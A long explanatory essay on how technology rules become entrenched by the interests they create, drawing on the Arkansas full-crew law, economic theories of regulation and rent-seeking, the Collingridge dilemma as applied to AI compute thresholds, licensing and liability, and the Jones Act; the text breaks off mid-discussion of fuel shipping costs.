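# How early technology rules become entrenched by the interests they create

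## What it means for a rule to outlive its reason

In 1907 Arkansas made it an offence for a railroad to run a long freight train without a fireman, who tended the steam engine's furnace. By the 1960s most engines ran on diesel and had no furnace. The law still required the fireman, and the state's voters had refused to repeal it.

In many cases, a legislature writes a rule to deal with a problem, people arrange their work and investments around the rule, and when the problem changes, those people have their own reasons to keep it. Political scientists have been writing about how policies create their own politics since at least the 1930s, with familiar examples from transport, farming and the professions. The issue has come up again with artificial intelligence because governments are writing the first AI rules while knowing little about what the technology will do next.

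### The basic terms

A rule is entrenched when it survives because those it benefits defend it, whether or not its original reason still holds. Other writers use the word more widely. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) start from formal entrenchment, where legal procedure makes change difficult, as with a constitution that is hard to amend. They argue that politicians get the same effect by passing policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. In *Democracy's Long Game*, the sociologist Paul Starr, interviewed by DiMaggio, uses the word for the foundational features of a whole society that are hardest to change. Saint-Paul (2022), in *Book Review*, takes from Starr's work the sense most useful for single rules, which is that policies that benefit some interest groups can persist despite later events.

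A rule's rationale is the problem that its makers publicly said it would solve. Their private motives are a separate matter and usually harder to determine. The stated purpose of the Arkansas law was safety. According to *Firemen v. Chicago, R. I. & P. R. Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that upheld the law, the legislature passed it along with headlight standards and regulations on trains that block crossings.

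An incumbent is a firm, worker or body already established under a rule and adapted to it. A rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, and the rents discussed here arise because a rule limits who can enter a market or how much they can supply. Many U.S. states, for example, have required a hospital to obtain a "certificate of need" from officials before it builds or expands. *After CON* explains that the original aim was to discourage expensive and unnecessary capital spending. The hospital already in town is the incumbent, and if the requirement keeps a rival away and lets the hospital charge more, the extra income is a rent. The U.S. Department of Justice, commenting on an Alaska bill, warned that incumbents may use the application process itself, and not only its outcome, to protect their revenues. A long hearing uses up a newcomer's time and money even when the newcomer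 wins.

Regulatory capture is the steering of a rule or regulator towards the interests of the regulated and away from the public's. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the steering must be consistent or repeated, and must come from the intent and action of the industry itself. Capture is about whom a rule serves, though it often accompanies entrenchment, which is about why a rule lasts. In Arkansas, the regulated railroads spent years trying to get rid of the law, while the railroad unions defended it. Carpenter and Moss do allow that a union can capture a rule, but anyone who looked only for an industry running its own regulator would miss the unions' role in keeping the law.

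### Four reasons an old rule survives

An old rule may survive because it still works, because it has acquired a new and valid purpose, because nobody has found time to change it, or because its beneficiaries block change. Only the last is entrenchment by interests. A rule's survival alone does not show which of these explanations is correct.

A rule that seems to have outlived its reason may still work. The railroads called the firemen's jobs "featherbedding", meaning pay for unnecessary work, and a lower federal court agreed that the crew law had no substantial effect on safety. But an arbitration board, to which Congress had sent the national dispute over crew sizes in 1963, reached more mixed findings. The board thought that railroads could do without firemen in most freight and yard service. It also found no evidence that the existing firemen did nothing useful, and it wanted to keep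 firemen on yard engines without a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the driver collapses. A substantial share of the engines in Arkansas had no such device. Accidents also rose between 1964 and 1966 while crews were shrinking, although the lower court called it speculation to connect the two.

The unions also argued that the job had changed. Trains had become longer and faster and more cars were using the crossings, so a second person watching from the cab was more useful than before. Whether this is a new purpose or the old one depends on how broadly one describes the law's rationale. If the law was meant to keep a furnace burning, its rationale disappeared with steam, but if it was meant to put enough people aboard to run a train safely, the rationale may never have lapsed. Critics of a rule tend to describe its purpose narrowly and defenders broadly, and the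 choice of description can settle the argument before anyone looks at evidence.

New purposes for old rules deserve some suspicion too. States now say that certificates of need also protect access to care in underserved areas. That could be true, or people could have found this justification after deciding to keep the law. A reasonable check is whether anyone would pass the same rule today for the new purpose alone.

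A rule can also outlive its reason through simple neglect, because legislatures have little time and the American system offers many ways to block a bill. Carpenter and Moss use a workplace standard on cotton dust to show how easily people mistake neglect for something more sinister. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the standard once they complied with it. He presumed that they now liked it because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the filibuster and presidential veto, or broad public support for the standard could also explain the firms' silence.

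Neglect does not explain very well why Arkansas kept its full crew law. The legislature was still revising railroad law, adding safety requirements in 1951 and 1953 and repealing some outdated ones in 1965. In 1958, 55.51% of voters chose to keep the crew law, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Repeal of Full Crew Laws, Initiative 1 (1958)*. The remaining explanation is support from those who benefited. *Time* described trains stopping at the state border to pick up one or two extra men and dropping them off on the way out, and attributed such laws to persuasive union lobbying.

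These reasons can also work together. A rule that legislators have no time to revisit is easy to defend, because its beneficiaries only need to keep it off the agenda.

### A three-part test

To show that interests have kept a rule alive past its reason, one must establish that the original rationale has lapsed, that the rule gave its defenders income, work or authority they would lose without it, and that their actions helped the rule survive. The same test can be applied to the Jones Act, the 1920 law on American coastal shipping, and to an AI statute passed last year.

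The first part is stricter than the definition of entrenchment. Interests can defend a good rule as well as a bad one, and some people want certain rules to be hard to undo for that reason. Carpenter and Moss make a similar allowance for capture. In what they call weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation.

Their own standard of proof for capture is close to this test. It requires an account of the public interest that evidence could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift. They find that claims of capture very often leave out action and intent. They think US airline regulation comes closest to meeting the full standard, but they have doubts about action and intent even there.

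It is hard to show that the defenders' action mattered, partly because motive is easy to find and proves little. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Even a written statement of motive is limited evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, arguing that the new railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows what one interested man predicted, not whether the commission went on to behave that way.

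Entrenchment is also hard to identify because it requires explaining why a rule was not repealed. A lobby that defeats a repeal bill in an open vote leaves a record, but if legislators never draft the bill because they expect the lobby to defeat it, there is no record and the result looks just like neglect. A lobby can also spend a great deal defending a rule that would have survived anyway.

It helps to compare places where a rule's defenders are strong with places where they are weak, or to compare one place before and after the defenders' stake changes. Arkansas is an example of the second comparison. In 1970, a measure to repeal the state's railroad crew laws failed with 54.07% against, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1970)*. A 1972 measure repealed the laws but also protected current employees against losing their jobs or earnings. It passed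 with 62.71%, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*. The votes against repeal fell by about 71,000, although nearly 50,000 more people voted on the question.

This is roughly what we would expect if concern for the workers' jobs had kept the law in place. But this is only one pair of elections, and 1972 was a presidential year with a larger electorate. So the Arkansas case fits the second part of the test well and the third fairly well. The first part is doubtful, because the Supreme Court called the evidence on the need for firemen conflicting and to a considerable extent inconclusive, and left the question to the legislature.

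### Collingridge's dilemma

Because rules are so hard to remove, there is good reason to wait until one knows enough to write a good one, but waiting can make the technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made this well-known argument in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in the life of a technology, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they do know, but by then "control has become costly and slow".

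A technology becomes hard to change partly because other technologies come to depend on it and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes the political difficulty more, arguing that by the time the harms are clear, constituencies with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, and instead advised making decisions that are easy to correct. That meant keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs when nobody knows what a mistake will cost to fix. The case studies included nuclear power and system-built tower blocks, but the advice also applies fairly well to statutes. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to work out in advance whom a technology will affect, or how to give those people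 real influence. This gap matters for entrenchment because the firms and workers who would gain from a later change in a rule often do not exist yet, so they cannot argue for it.

The dilemma applies both to rules and to their absence. A legislature that acts early has to guess at the harms, and by the time the guess proves wrong, firms have spent money on complying and officials have built careers on enforcement. If the legislature waits instead, companies, customers and investors build on the assumption that no rule is coming, and they will resist one when it arrives. The legal procedures that slow repeal also slow new laws, so they protect whichever situation came first.

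People who write about AI law draw opposite lessons from this. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany writes that lawmakers who move too early may discourage discovery, while those who wait too long may face new billionaires ready to capture the regulators. *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay critical of early regulation, quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach for the opposing view that it is better to govern a technology early in its development than to regulate it once it is deeply entrenched. Carpenter and Moss give some support to Wallach's worry. They describe "corrosive capture", in which firms get existing rules weakened or removed, and think much of the recent alarm about capture has been about this rather than about protected markets.

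*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma real but far from absolute. Millions of dirty cars were on American roads before anyone began to clean them up, but control did catch up, partly because the pollutants were familiar even when the engines were new. Civil aviation became very safe because a fairly small number of competent organisations built precaution into their equipment and routines. According to the article, more trouble is likely from technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that seems to fit general-purpose AI quite well.

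### Three kinds of AI rule

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model falls under a rule. Training is the process in which a developer adjusts a model by running it over large amounts of data. The computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic, and the threshold applies to the total number of operations, not their speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that thresholds are appealing because more computation generally goes with a more capable model, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Small companies and universities mostly stay below the threshold because they cannot afford to cross it. But computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes over time. Research cited in the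 article estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training computation about every nine months. At that pace, after three years a developer could match an older model with a sixteenth of the computation, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it.

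A licensing requirement means someone must get official permission before acting. It can apply to people, such as doctors, or to developing or releasing a product. Both kinds have been proposed for AI. Skladany wants AI engineers to be licensed as doctors, lawyers and hairstylists are, with checks on ethics and expertise that become stricter as models become more powerful. A licence for a model would require the developer to satisfy a regulator before training it or putting it on the market. Under either kind, those who already have permission may come to value the fact that others do not.

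A liability rule determines who pays when something goes wrong. Courts usually apply it after the event, and nobody needs permission in advance. The rule may make a developer pay only for carelessness, or for any harm its product causes, or it may shield the developer from some claims. Judges develop much of the rule by deciding particular cases, such as whether a developer should have foreseen a certain harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that, under existing law, a court could treat a very large training run as a sign that harm was foreseeable. A place with no AI statute therefore still has a liability rule of sorts.

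## Theory: how a rule produces its own defenders

Any of these AI rules would benefit some people more than others. Economists and political scientists have studied since the 1960s whether the people who benefit from a rule can keep it in place, mostly by looking at railroads, oil, airlines and pensions. Their theories fit together fairly well, although some explain how a group wins a favour but do little to explain why it lasts.

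### Small groups with large stakes

The theory starts with Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The members of a group may all want the same law, but each can benefit from it without helping to pay for the campaign, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley, 2015) explains that small groups have an advantage because each member has a large stake in the result. Ten firms that each stand to gain a million dollars will probably pay for a lobbyist, while a million households that each stand to lose ten dollars probably won't, and most of them will never hear about the law.

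George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, took this point about compact groups from Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), and applied it to regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may want cash subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products (as when butter producers try to suppress margarine), or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of them. American quotas on imported oil, for example, cost consumers about 5 billion dollars a year. The industry would have been equally happy with 2.5 billion in cash if existing refiners had not had to split it with every new refinery.

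Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks competed only weakly with railroads, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road quality is a public-interest reason, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

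The theory is overstated, as a retrospective in ProMarket argues. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a more moderate version, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, because they can bear the cost of complying more easily. Peltzman's examples include the tests that new drugs must pass and the American banking reforms of 2010. Viscusi suspected the same of the cotton dust standard.

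Stigler's theory has a more serious gap for present purposes: it treats making a rule and removing it in the same way. Lott and Reynolds (1989), in *Production Costs and Deregulation*, point out that in this tradition politicians deregulate when opposition to a rule begins to outweigh support for it. On that view, a rule's history does not affect whether it survives. The rule lasts because its beneficiaries are still the stronger side, and they could presumably win it again if it disappeared.

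### The transitional gains trap

Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) offers a reason why the past matters. Tullock noticed that many programmes designed to help an industry do not seem to leave the people in it any better off. His explanation was that the gains went to whoever was there at the start. Everyone who came later had to buy their way in at a price that already included the expected benefit. Economists call this capitalisation. Tullock's example was the taxi medallion, a tradable permit of the kind New York City issues, but an invented permit makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

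Suppose a city decides that nobody may run a certain business without a permit. It gives away 1,000 permits, lets the holders sell them, and never issues any more. The shortage raises prices, so each permit brings in a rent of 10,000 dollars a year, on top of what the owner's work and equipment would earn elsewhere. If investors can get 5 percent on other assets of similar risk, they will pay whatever sum would yield 10,000 dollars at that rate:

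price = yearly rent ÷ discount rate = 10,000 ÷ 0.05 = 200,000 dollars

The first holder got the permit for nothing and can sell it for 200,000 dollars. The second holder pays that price and collects 10,000 a year, the same 5 percent return as any other investment. If the city then abolishes the limit, the rent disappears and the permit becomes worthless. The second holder loses the full 200,000 dollars, some of it perhaps borrowed, while the first holder keeps the money from the sale.

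Suppose the business has a million customers. The permits bring in 10 million dollars a year in total, so each customer pays an extra 10 dollars a year. At the same 5 percent, permanently removing that charge is worth 200 dollars to each customer. A permit holder therefore has a thousand times as much at stake as a customer, although each group has 200 million dollars at stake in total.

The customers' total is in fact somewhat larger because, as Tullock explains in *Achieving Deregulation* (1978), a lower price lets people buy the service who could not afford it before, and their benefit costs the producers nothing. If this adds a dollar a year per head, repeal is worth 220 million dollars to consumers and costs the holders 200 million. Consumers could pay the holders in full and still have 20 million left. Tullock recommended buying out the holders of a privilege in this way. Many of the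 losers would be people who bought shares on their banker's advice long after the monopoly began, and paying them also makes a reform easier to pass. In nineteenth-century England, reformers abolished a number of useless government posts but let the men who held them keep their salaries until they died, and nobody fought the change.

Buyouts are harder in practice. Tullock admitted that it may be impossible to work out who should pay and who should receive. Also, if people expect the government to buy out old privileges, permits keep their price and new privileges become more attractive to seek.

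How much buyers lose from repeal depends on how long they expected the rule to last. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, imagined Alaska handing out its oil money to residents. Outsiders would move there until life was no better than in Seattle, but fewer would come if they thought the payments might stop. The same reasoning applies to the permit. If buyers think there is a 5 percent chance each year that the city will abolish the limit, they will pay only about 100,000 dollars for it, and repeal will cost them half as much. A rule that people believe is temporary when they buy should therefore create weaker defenders than one they believe is permanent.

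### Money that repeal cannot recover

People also spend money competing for privileges. If the city's permits will be worth 200 million dollars, applicants have reason to spend up to that amount on lawyers, lobbyists and favours. This spending is a loss to society, because the lawyers and lobbyists could have done other work.

McCormick, Shughart and Tollison (1984) applied this idea to repeal in *The disinterest in deregulation*. The Cato Institute's *Libertarian Advice* credits them and Tullock with the argument that much of the cost of regulation is sunk, meaning that nobody can get it back. Stopping the permit scheme before it began might have saved society as much as 220 million dollars, with 200 million from avoiding wasted effort and 20 million from serving customers who would otherwise go without. Repealing it later saves only the 20 million. Consumers also gain 200 million from repeal,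 but that is a transfer from the permit holders. Economists and reformers may reasonably decide to spend their time on another cause, leaving the holders with hardly any opponents.

This argument is strongest for old rules that nobody is fighting over. Where incumbents still pay lobbyists every year to protect a rule, repeal would end that spending. Tullock also thought that regulated firms usually adopt wasteful methods, and repeal would end that waste too. Airlines that could not compete on price, for example, offered better service than passengers would have chosen to pay for.

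### Investments made to fit a rule

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, argue that rules persist because people invest in order to benefit from them, which makes the rules worth more to those people than before. They object that the usual account, based on the strength of interest groups, does not explain what the earlier rule changed. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they are presumably strong enough to get one where none exists, so the earlier subsidy does not explain the present one.

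Their model has one firm, one politician and two periods. The firm can work in sector A or sector B, and it pays a cost each time it moves. A policy such as a subsidy makes B more profitable. In the second period the firm can offer the politician a contribution to adopt the policy, and the politician weighs the money against the harm to society.

In an invented example of the model, the firm earns 100 in A. In B it earns 130 with the subsidy and 70 without it. Moving costs 20, and the subsidy costs the public 80. The politician will give up two dollars of society's wealth for one dollar of personal gain.

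| In the second period | Firm starts in A | Firm starts in B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the subsidy | 130 − 20 = 110 | 130 |
| Firm's profit without it | 100 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Most the firm would pay for it | 10 | 50 |
| Net loss to society from it | 70 | 30 |
| Least the politician would accept | 35 | 15 |
| Result | No subsidy | Subsidy |

If there was a subsidy in the first period, the firm moved to B to collect it and now lobbies successfully to keep it. If there was none, the firm stayed in A, where a subsidy is worth less than it would cost to get. So the same firm and politician end up with different outcomes depending on the first period's policy. If moving were free, the firm would pay up to 30 wherever it started and the politician would accept 25, so the subsidy would pass whatever the earlier policy was. The model therefore predicts that rules last longer when people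 have sunk more money into adapting to them.

Coate and Morris conclude from this that a government may refuse to adopt a temporary policy that would benefit everyone for a while, because it correctly expects that the policy will never end.

The result depends on the assumption that only the firm can lobby. If the public could organise and make a counter-offer, the wasteful subsidy would fail. Coate and Morris also mention simpler explanations for persistence. People may fight harder to keep something than they would have fought to get it. The beneficiaries of a new policy may also learn from it who else benefits, which makes it easier for them to organise.

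### How policies change politics

Political scientists study the same problem as policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) reviewed the early research and separated several effects that other scholars had tended to lump together.

A policy can create benefits that people organise to protect. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans formed a movement to demand more. A policy can also strengthen an organisation directly. In Sweden the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a good reason to join a union. Olson had seen something similar in American agriculture, where he wrote that the government had created the Farm Bureau, the main farmers' lobby. This is another answer to Coate and Morris's objection, because the group that defends the policy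 barely existed before it.

Pierson was most interested in a third effect, which he called lock-in. People make commitments around a policy until changing course would mean large losses for everybody. In the American public pension system, for example, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private savings would force one generation to pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. Ronald Reagan could not get around this problem, but Margaret Thatcher could because Britain's earnings-related scheme was too young to have built up the same obligations.

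Lock-in, unlike entrenchment, doesn't depend on a group defending the rule. Even if pensioners had no lobby, politicians would still have to find the money for the double payment. Pierson adds that lock-in tends to remove a subject from politics, since people stop proposing alternatives that have become unrealistic. Silence about an old rule can therefore also mean that changing it would cost too much.

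### Voters who don't know whether they would gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a bad rule can survive a fair vote, even without lobbying, when people cannot tell in advance whether they would gain from reform.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty of them know that they will gain 1,000 dollars each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1,000 dollars and 40 will lose 1,000, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 60 has one chance in three of gaining and two chances in three of losing, so on average each expects

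(1/3 × 1,000) − (2/3 × 1,000) = −333 dollars.

All 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. But if it had passed, the 40 certain winners and the 20 lucky ones would have formed a majority of 60 and voted to keep it. This result doesn't require voters to be risk-averse or misinformed about the odds.

The bias favours whatever is already in place, because voters can reverse a reform once they learn that it hurts most of them, but never find out that a reform they rejected would have helped most of them. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the article of the same title, adds that people will move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known its effects beforehand. This is close to the mechanism in Coate and Morris, except that it protects the reform.

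Compensation can change the vote. The winners gain $60,000 in total and the losers lose $40,000, so the winners could cover all the losses and still come out ahead. If they promised to do so, none of the 60 would risk a loss. The job protection in Arkansas's 1972 repeal measure may have worked the same way.

### Policies that fail to win defenders

A rule may not last once it has passed. Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that many policies never build a constituency, and that scholars have paid too little attention to those that don't.

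A law sometimes fails to create defenders because its benefits are spread too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on a dozen struggling cities. By the time it had enough votes in Congress, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same amount of money. Nobody received enough to care about, and the programme was merged into another funding stream a few years later. A law can also be undone when the losing side keeps the means to fight back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the procedures for passing tax bills alone, and lobbyists gradually won new loopholes. Patashnik and Zelizer also think laws are more fragile when they pass narrowly or their benefits arrive late.

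A more surprising case is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which helped older Americans pay for prescription drugs. It passed by a large majority and benefited one of the best-organised groups in the country. The richest pensioners had to pay up to 800 dollars extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum, and support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who had the most to gain. Congress repealed the law about a year later. So a large benefit is not enough to make people defend a law if they believe they are losing from it.

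Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, go further and argue that negative feedback, in which a policy weakens its own support, is probably very common. A policy may impose losses that an organised group did not expect. Rival politicians may persuade voters that it threatens something they already have, as they did in 1988. Or people may think of alternatives that were not available when the legislature first acted. All of these could happen to the invented permit. A rent of 10,000 dollars a year pays for lobbyists, but it also gives outsiders a reason to design a service that does not need a permit.

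These criticisms weaken Tullock's argument less than they seem to. Several of the fragile laws that Patashnik and Zelizer describe took a privilege away from an organised group to give everyone else a small benefit. The public then lost interest and the group came back, as Olson would have predicted. Their evidence counts much more strongly against the hope that any popular reform will entrench itself. Galvin and Thurston give the Democratic Party the same warning in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*.

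The two sides would therefore look for different things in a new rule. Olson, Tullock, and Coate and Morris would expect it to survive if a few people each have a lot to lose and have bought or built something that depends on it, and if the cost to everyone else is small and hard to see. Patashnik and Zelizer would ask whether the benefits come early and are visible to the recipients, and whether opponents still have somewhere to organise. Jacobs and Weaver would pay more attention to whether the losses are growing and whether anyone has a better alternative. A permit scheme with rich holders and a cheap new substitute meets some of the conditions for survival and some for repeal, and the theories do not predict which would prevail.

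### Making a good rule hard to undo

Tullock recommended staying out of the trap. AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) quotes his advice to "prevent our descendants from having ever more such dead-weight losses". It finds a similar warning in Adam Smith, who wanted governments to remove old trade protections slowly and avoid creating new ones.

Wansley instead argues that if interest groups decide which rules survive, reformers should create groups that want good rules, a strategy he calls "virtuous capture". A carbon tax, for example, would benefit a scattered public and future generations, but its costs would fall on a rich and organised fossil fuel industry that can block it. A government could first subsidise clean energy companies, which would lobby for a carbon tax out of self-interest as they grew.

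Wansley gives three reasons why the fossil fuel industry might not block the subsidies too. Managers and shareholders often care too little about distant threats. An industry that dominates national politics may be weaker in some states, where its rivals can get started. And an industry can stop a tax on itself more easily than a subsidy for others. Wansley argues that laws that shifted power between interest groups led to rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change that powerful industries had previously blocked.

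In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld made a related case, also about climate change, where time is short and people give too much weight to immediate costs. They argued that governments that know they will be tempted to give up later should choose policies that are hard to reverse from the start and that gain supporters over time.

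Whether it is wise to make a rule permanent depends on how likely the rule is to be good and how well later governments can tell good rules from bad ones. Suppose that repealing a good rule does as much harm as keeping a bad one, and that, if repeal were easy, a later government would repeal a good rule 20 percent of the time and a bad one 60 percent of the time. If the rule has an 80 percent chance of being good, making it permanent prevents a mistake in 16 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.2) and a correction in 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6), so permanence is better. If the chance is 70 percent, the figures are 14 and 18 percent, and easy repeal is better. Even people who are fairly confident in a rule may therefore have good reason to keep it open to change. The case for permanence is stronger when mistaken repeal would do irreversible damage.

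It also matters what the new defenders want. Wansley suggests enlisting insurers and lawyers. The insurers' interest seems closer to the public's, because they pay for accidents and so have a lasting reason to prevent them, while lawyers profit from liability and need lawsuits to continue. Clean energy companies are somewhere in between, because they would support a carbon tax but also want to keep their subsidies after the technology had become cheap. The safest allies are probably those who profit from the result a rule is meant to achieve, whichever method achieves it.

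### From predictions to frequencies

The theories make predictions that history could contradict. Rules that create tradable permits should outlast rules that don't, and rules that require expensive, specialised equipment should outlast those that firms can satisfy with ordinary staff and tools. Repeal should be more common where someone compensates those who would lose from it.

Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, made an early attempt at this kind of check. He found that when Congress deregulated American industries in the 1970s and early 1980s, it acted mainly where the owners' rents were small. It left television broadcasting alone, where capitalised rents were larger relative to the replacement cost of the industry's assets than in any other federally regulated industry. But Crandall found that agencies and courts had loosened rules in telephones and cable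 television, where large rents were at stake. Capitalised rents may therefore predict legislation better than court decisions.

We cannot learn from theory how often rules outlast the reasons for them. Pierson wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how common feedback effects were. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer repeated the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that researchers mostly chose cases where feedback had appeared. Someone who studied only surviving privileges might find capitalised rents behind nearly all of them, but would still not know what share of such privileges survive, because working that out also requires counting the rules that ended.

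## Coastal shipping: the Jones Act and its 2026 suspension

The Jones Act helps show who defends an old rule and why. In 2026 the US government suspended much of it for months, and its supporters and opponents had to say publicly what they thought it was worth. The act is one rule that has survived for more than a century, so it cannot show how often such rules survive.

The Jones Act governs cabotage, the transport of goods or people between ports in the same country. Most countries restrict cabotage in some way. The Lexington Institute (2026), which supports the act, counts cabotage laws in 105 countries, covering 85 percent of the world's coastline. The American restrictions are unusually strict. Olney (2020), in *Cabotage Sabotage?*, cites an index that ranks American maritime transport as the most restrictive among the OECD's rich member countries.

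### What the law requires

The Jones Act, section 27 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, requires goods shipped by water between two points in the United States to travel on ships that meet four conditions. An American yard must have built the ship. American citizens must hold at least 75 percent of the company that owns it. The ship must fly the US flag, which puts it under US law. All the officers and engineers must be citizens, as must at least three-quarters of the crew, and the rest must be permanent residents. A firm that breaks the rule can lose the cargo or be fined the cargo's value.

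Parts of the Jones Act were already old when it passed in 1920. Winston & Strawn's *Is the Jones Act Really 106 Years Old* traces the wording of an 1817 American law back to an English act of 1563. The United States suspended its cabotage laws during the First World War, when it had too few ships to both supply the war and carry domestic goods. According to Econofact, the losses of that war were the rationale for the 1920 act. The Congressional Research Service's *Shipping Under the Jones Act* (2019) explains that Congress wanted a merchant fleet that could carry the country's domestic waterborne trade and help the navy in wartime.

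Senator Wesley Jones of Washington state also had local reasons for the Act. Shippers in Seattle were avoiding the older law by sending cargo for Alaska to Vancouver by rail and then north on foreign ships. Jones closed this loophole by extending the law to transport "by land and water" and replacing "ports" with "points". Some of the Act's organised beneficiaries therefore existed before it passed.

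### A rule that grew more expensive

In the 1920s, building a ship in the United States cost about 20 percent more than building one abroad. An American-built tanker now costs about four times as much as a foreign one, and a container ship about five times as much. According to Olney, the gap widened because Japanese yards standardised their designs and became far more productive after the Second World War, and American yards did not keep up, partly because the Jones Act shielded them from competition. Korean and Chinese yards later copied the Japanese yards. After the war, the United States had 64 private yards able to build large merchant ships, and only a handful remain.

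The fleet shrank along with the shipyards. By Olney's count, the number of large ocean-going ships that qualify under the act fell from about 195 in 1997 to 92 in 2016. The requirement to build in America had therefore become much more burdensome, although Congress had hardly changed it.

Defenders of the act instead count qualifying vessels of all sizes, excluding passenger and crew boats. That number rose by 14 percent between 1991 and 2023, to 42,574, according to TTNews' *Trump's Jones Act waiver sparks long-term policy fight*. Most of these vessels are tugs, towboats and barges. Both counts can be right, because American yards are still fairly competitive at building small vessels. The act matters most for large oceangoing ships, which have become scarce.

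### Who depends on it

Each part of the industry has its own association. The Shipbuilders Council of America represents the yards, the American Waterways Operators represents tug and barge companies, and the Offshore Marine Service Association represents 170 companies that serve offshore energy. The American Maritime Partnership is a coalition for the whole domestic industry. The seafarers' unions also support the act, so a politician who backs it can please both employers and workers.

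These groups are good at showing legislators the local stakes. In May 2026 the law firm Adams & Reese, acting for maritime clients, organised a letter to Congress from more than 120 executives. Adams & Reese's *The Jones Act Waiver* (2026) identified 634 business locations in 41 states that the firm expected the suspension to harm. When Representative James Comer of Kentucky joined the campaign, his office pointed to the barge companies of Paducah, an inland river town. Those companies probably had little to fear directly from foreign ocean tankers, since other laws also make it hard for foreign vessels to work on inland rivers. But they have an interest in keeping the whole law intact, and they bring a district far from the sea into the campaign.

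*Does the Jones Act preserve US jobs in the maritime sector?* (Henning, 2020) attributes the industry's best-known figures, 650,000 jobs and $154 billion in annual output, to the American Waterways Operators. The job total covers jobs that the trade supports, and Adams & Reese count four jobs elsewhere in the economy for each one in a shipyard. The total does not measure how many jobs would disappear without the act. A port that received its fuel on a foreign ship, for example, would still need dockworkers and tugs.

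### What it costs everyone else

Nobody has good data on domestic trade before 1920, so economists cannot compare the years before and after the law. Olney compared shipments of the same goods into the same states between 1997 and 2016. The act covers domestic goods that travel by water, but not imports or goods that go by truck or rail. If it restricts trade, domestic water shipments should fall relative to the others as qualifying ships disappear. Olney found this pattern, with a 10 percent fall in the fleet's capacity associated with a 2.7 percent fall in domestic water shipments.

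The fleet might have shrunk because Americans wanted less shipping, which would reverse cause and effect. To address this, Olney compared the American decline with that of British shipbuilding, which faced the same Asian competition but did not depend on American demand for coastal transport. When Olney counted only the part of the American decline that matched the British one, the effect was slightly larger, at 3.4 percent.

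Kellogg and Sweeney (2025), in *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets*, estimated the law's cost in one industry. In 2018 and 2019, the East Coast imported fuel from across the Atlantic while Gulf Coast refineries exported the same fuels as far as Asia. Kellogg and Sweeney estimated what foreign tankers would charge to carry fuel from Houston to East Coast ports, including $1.84 a barrel to New York. For each month in which the price gap between the coasts exceeded the freight cost, their model redirected Gulf exports to the East Coast until they had replaced all the imports or run out.

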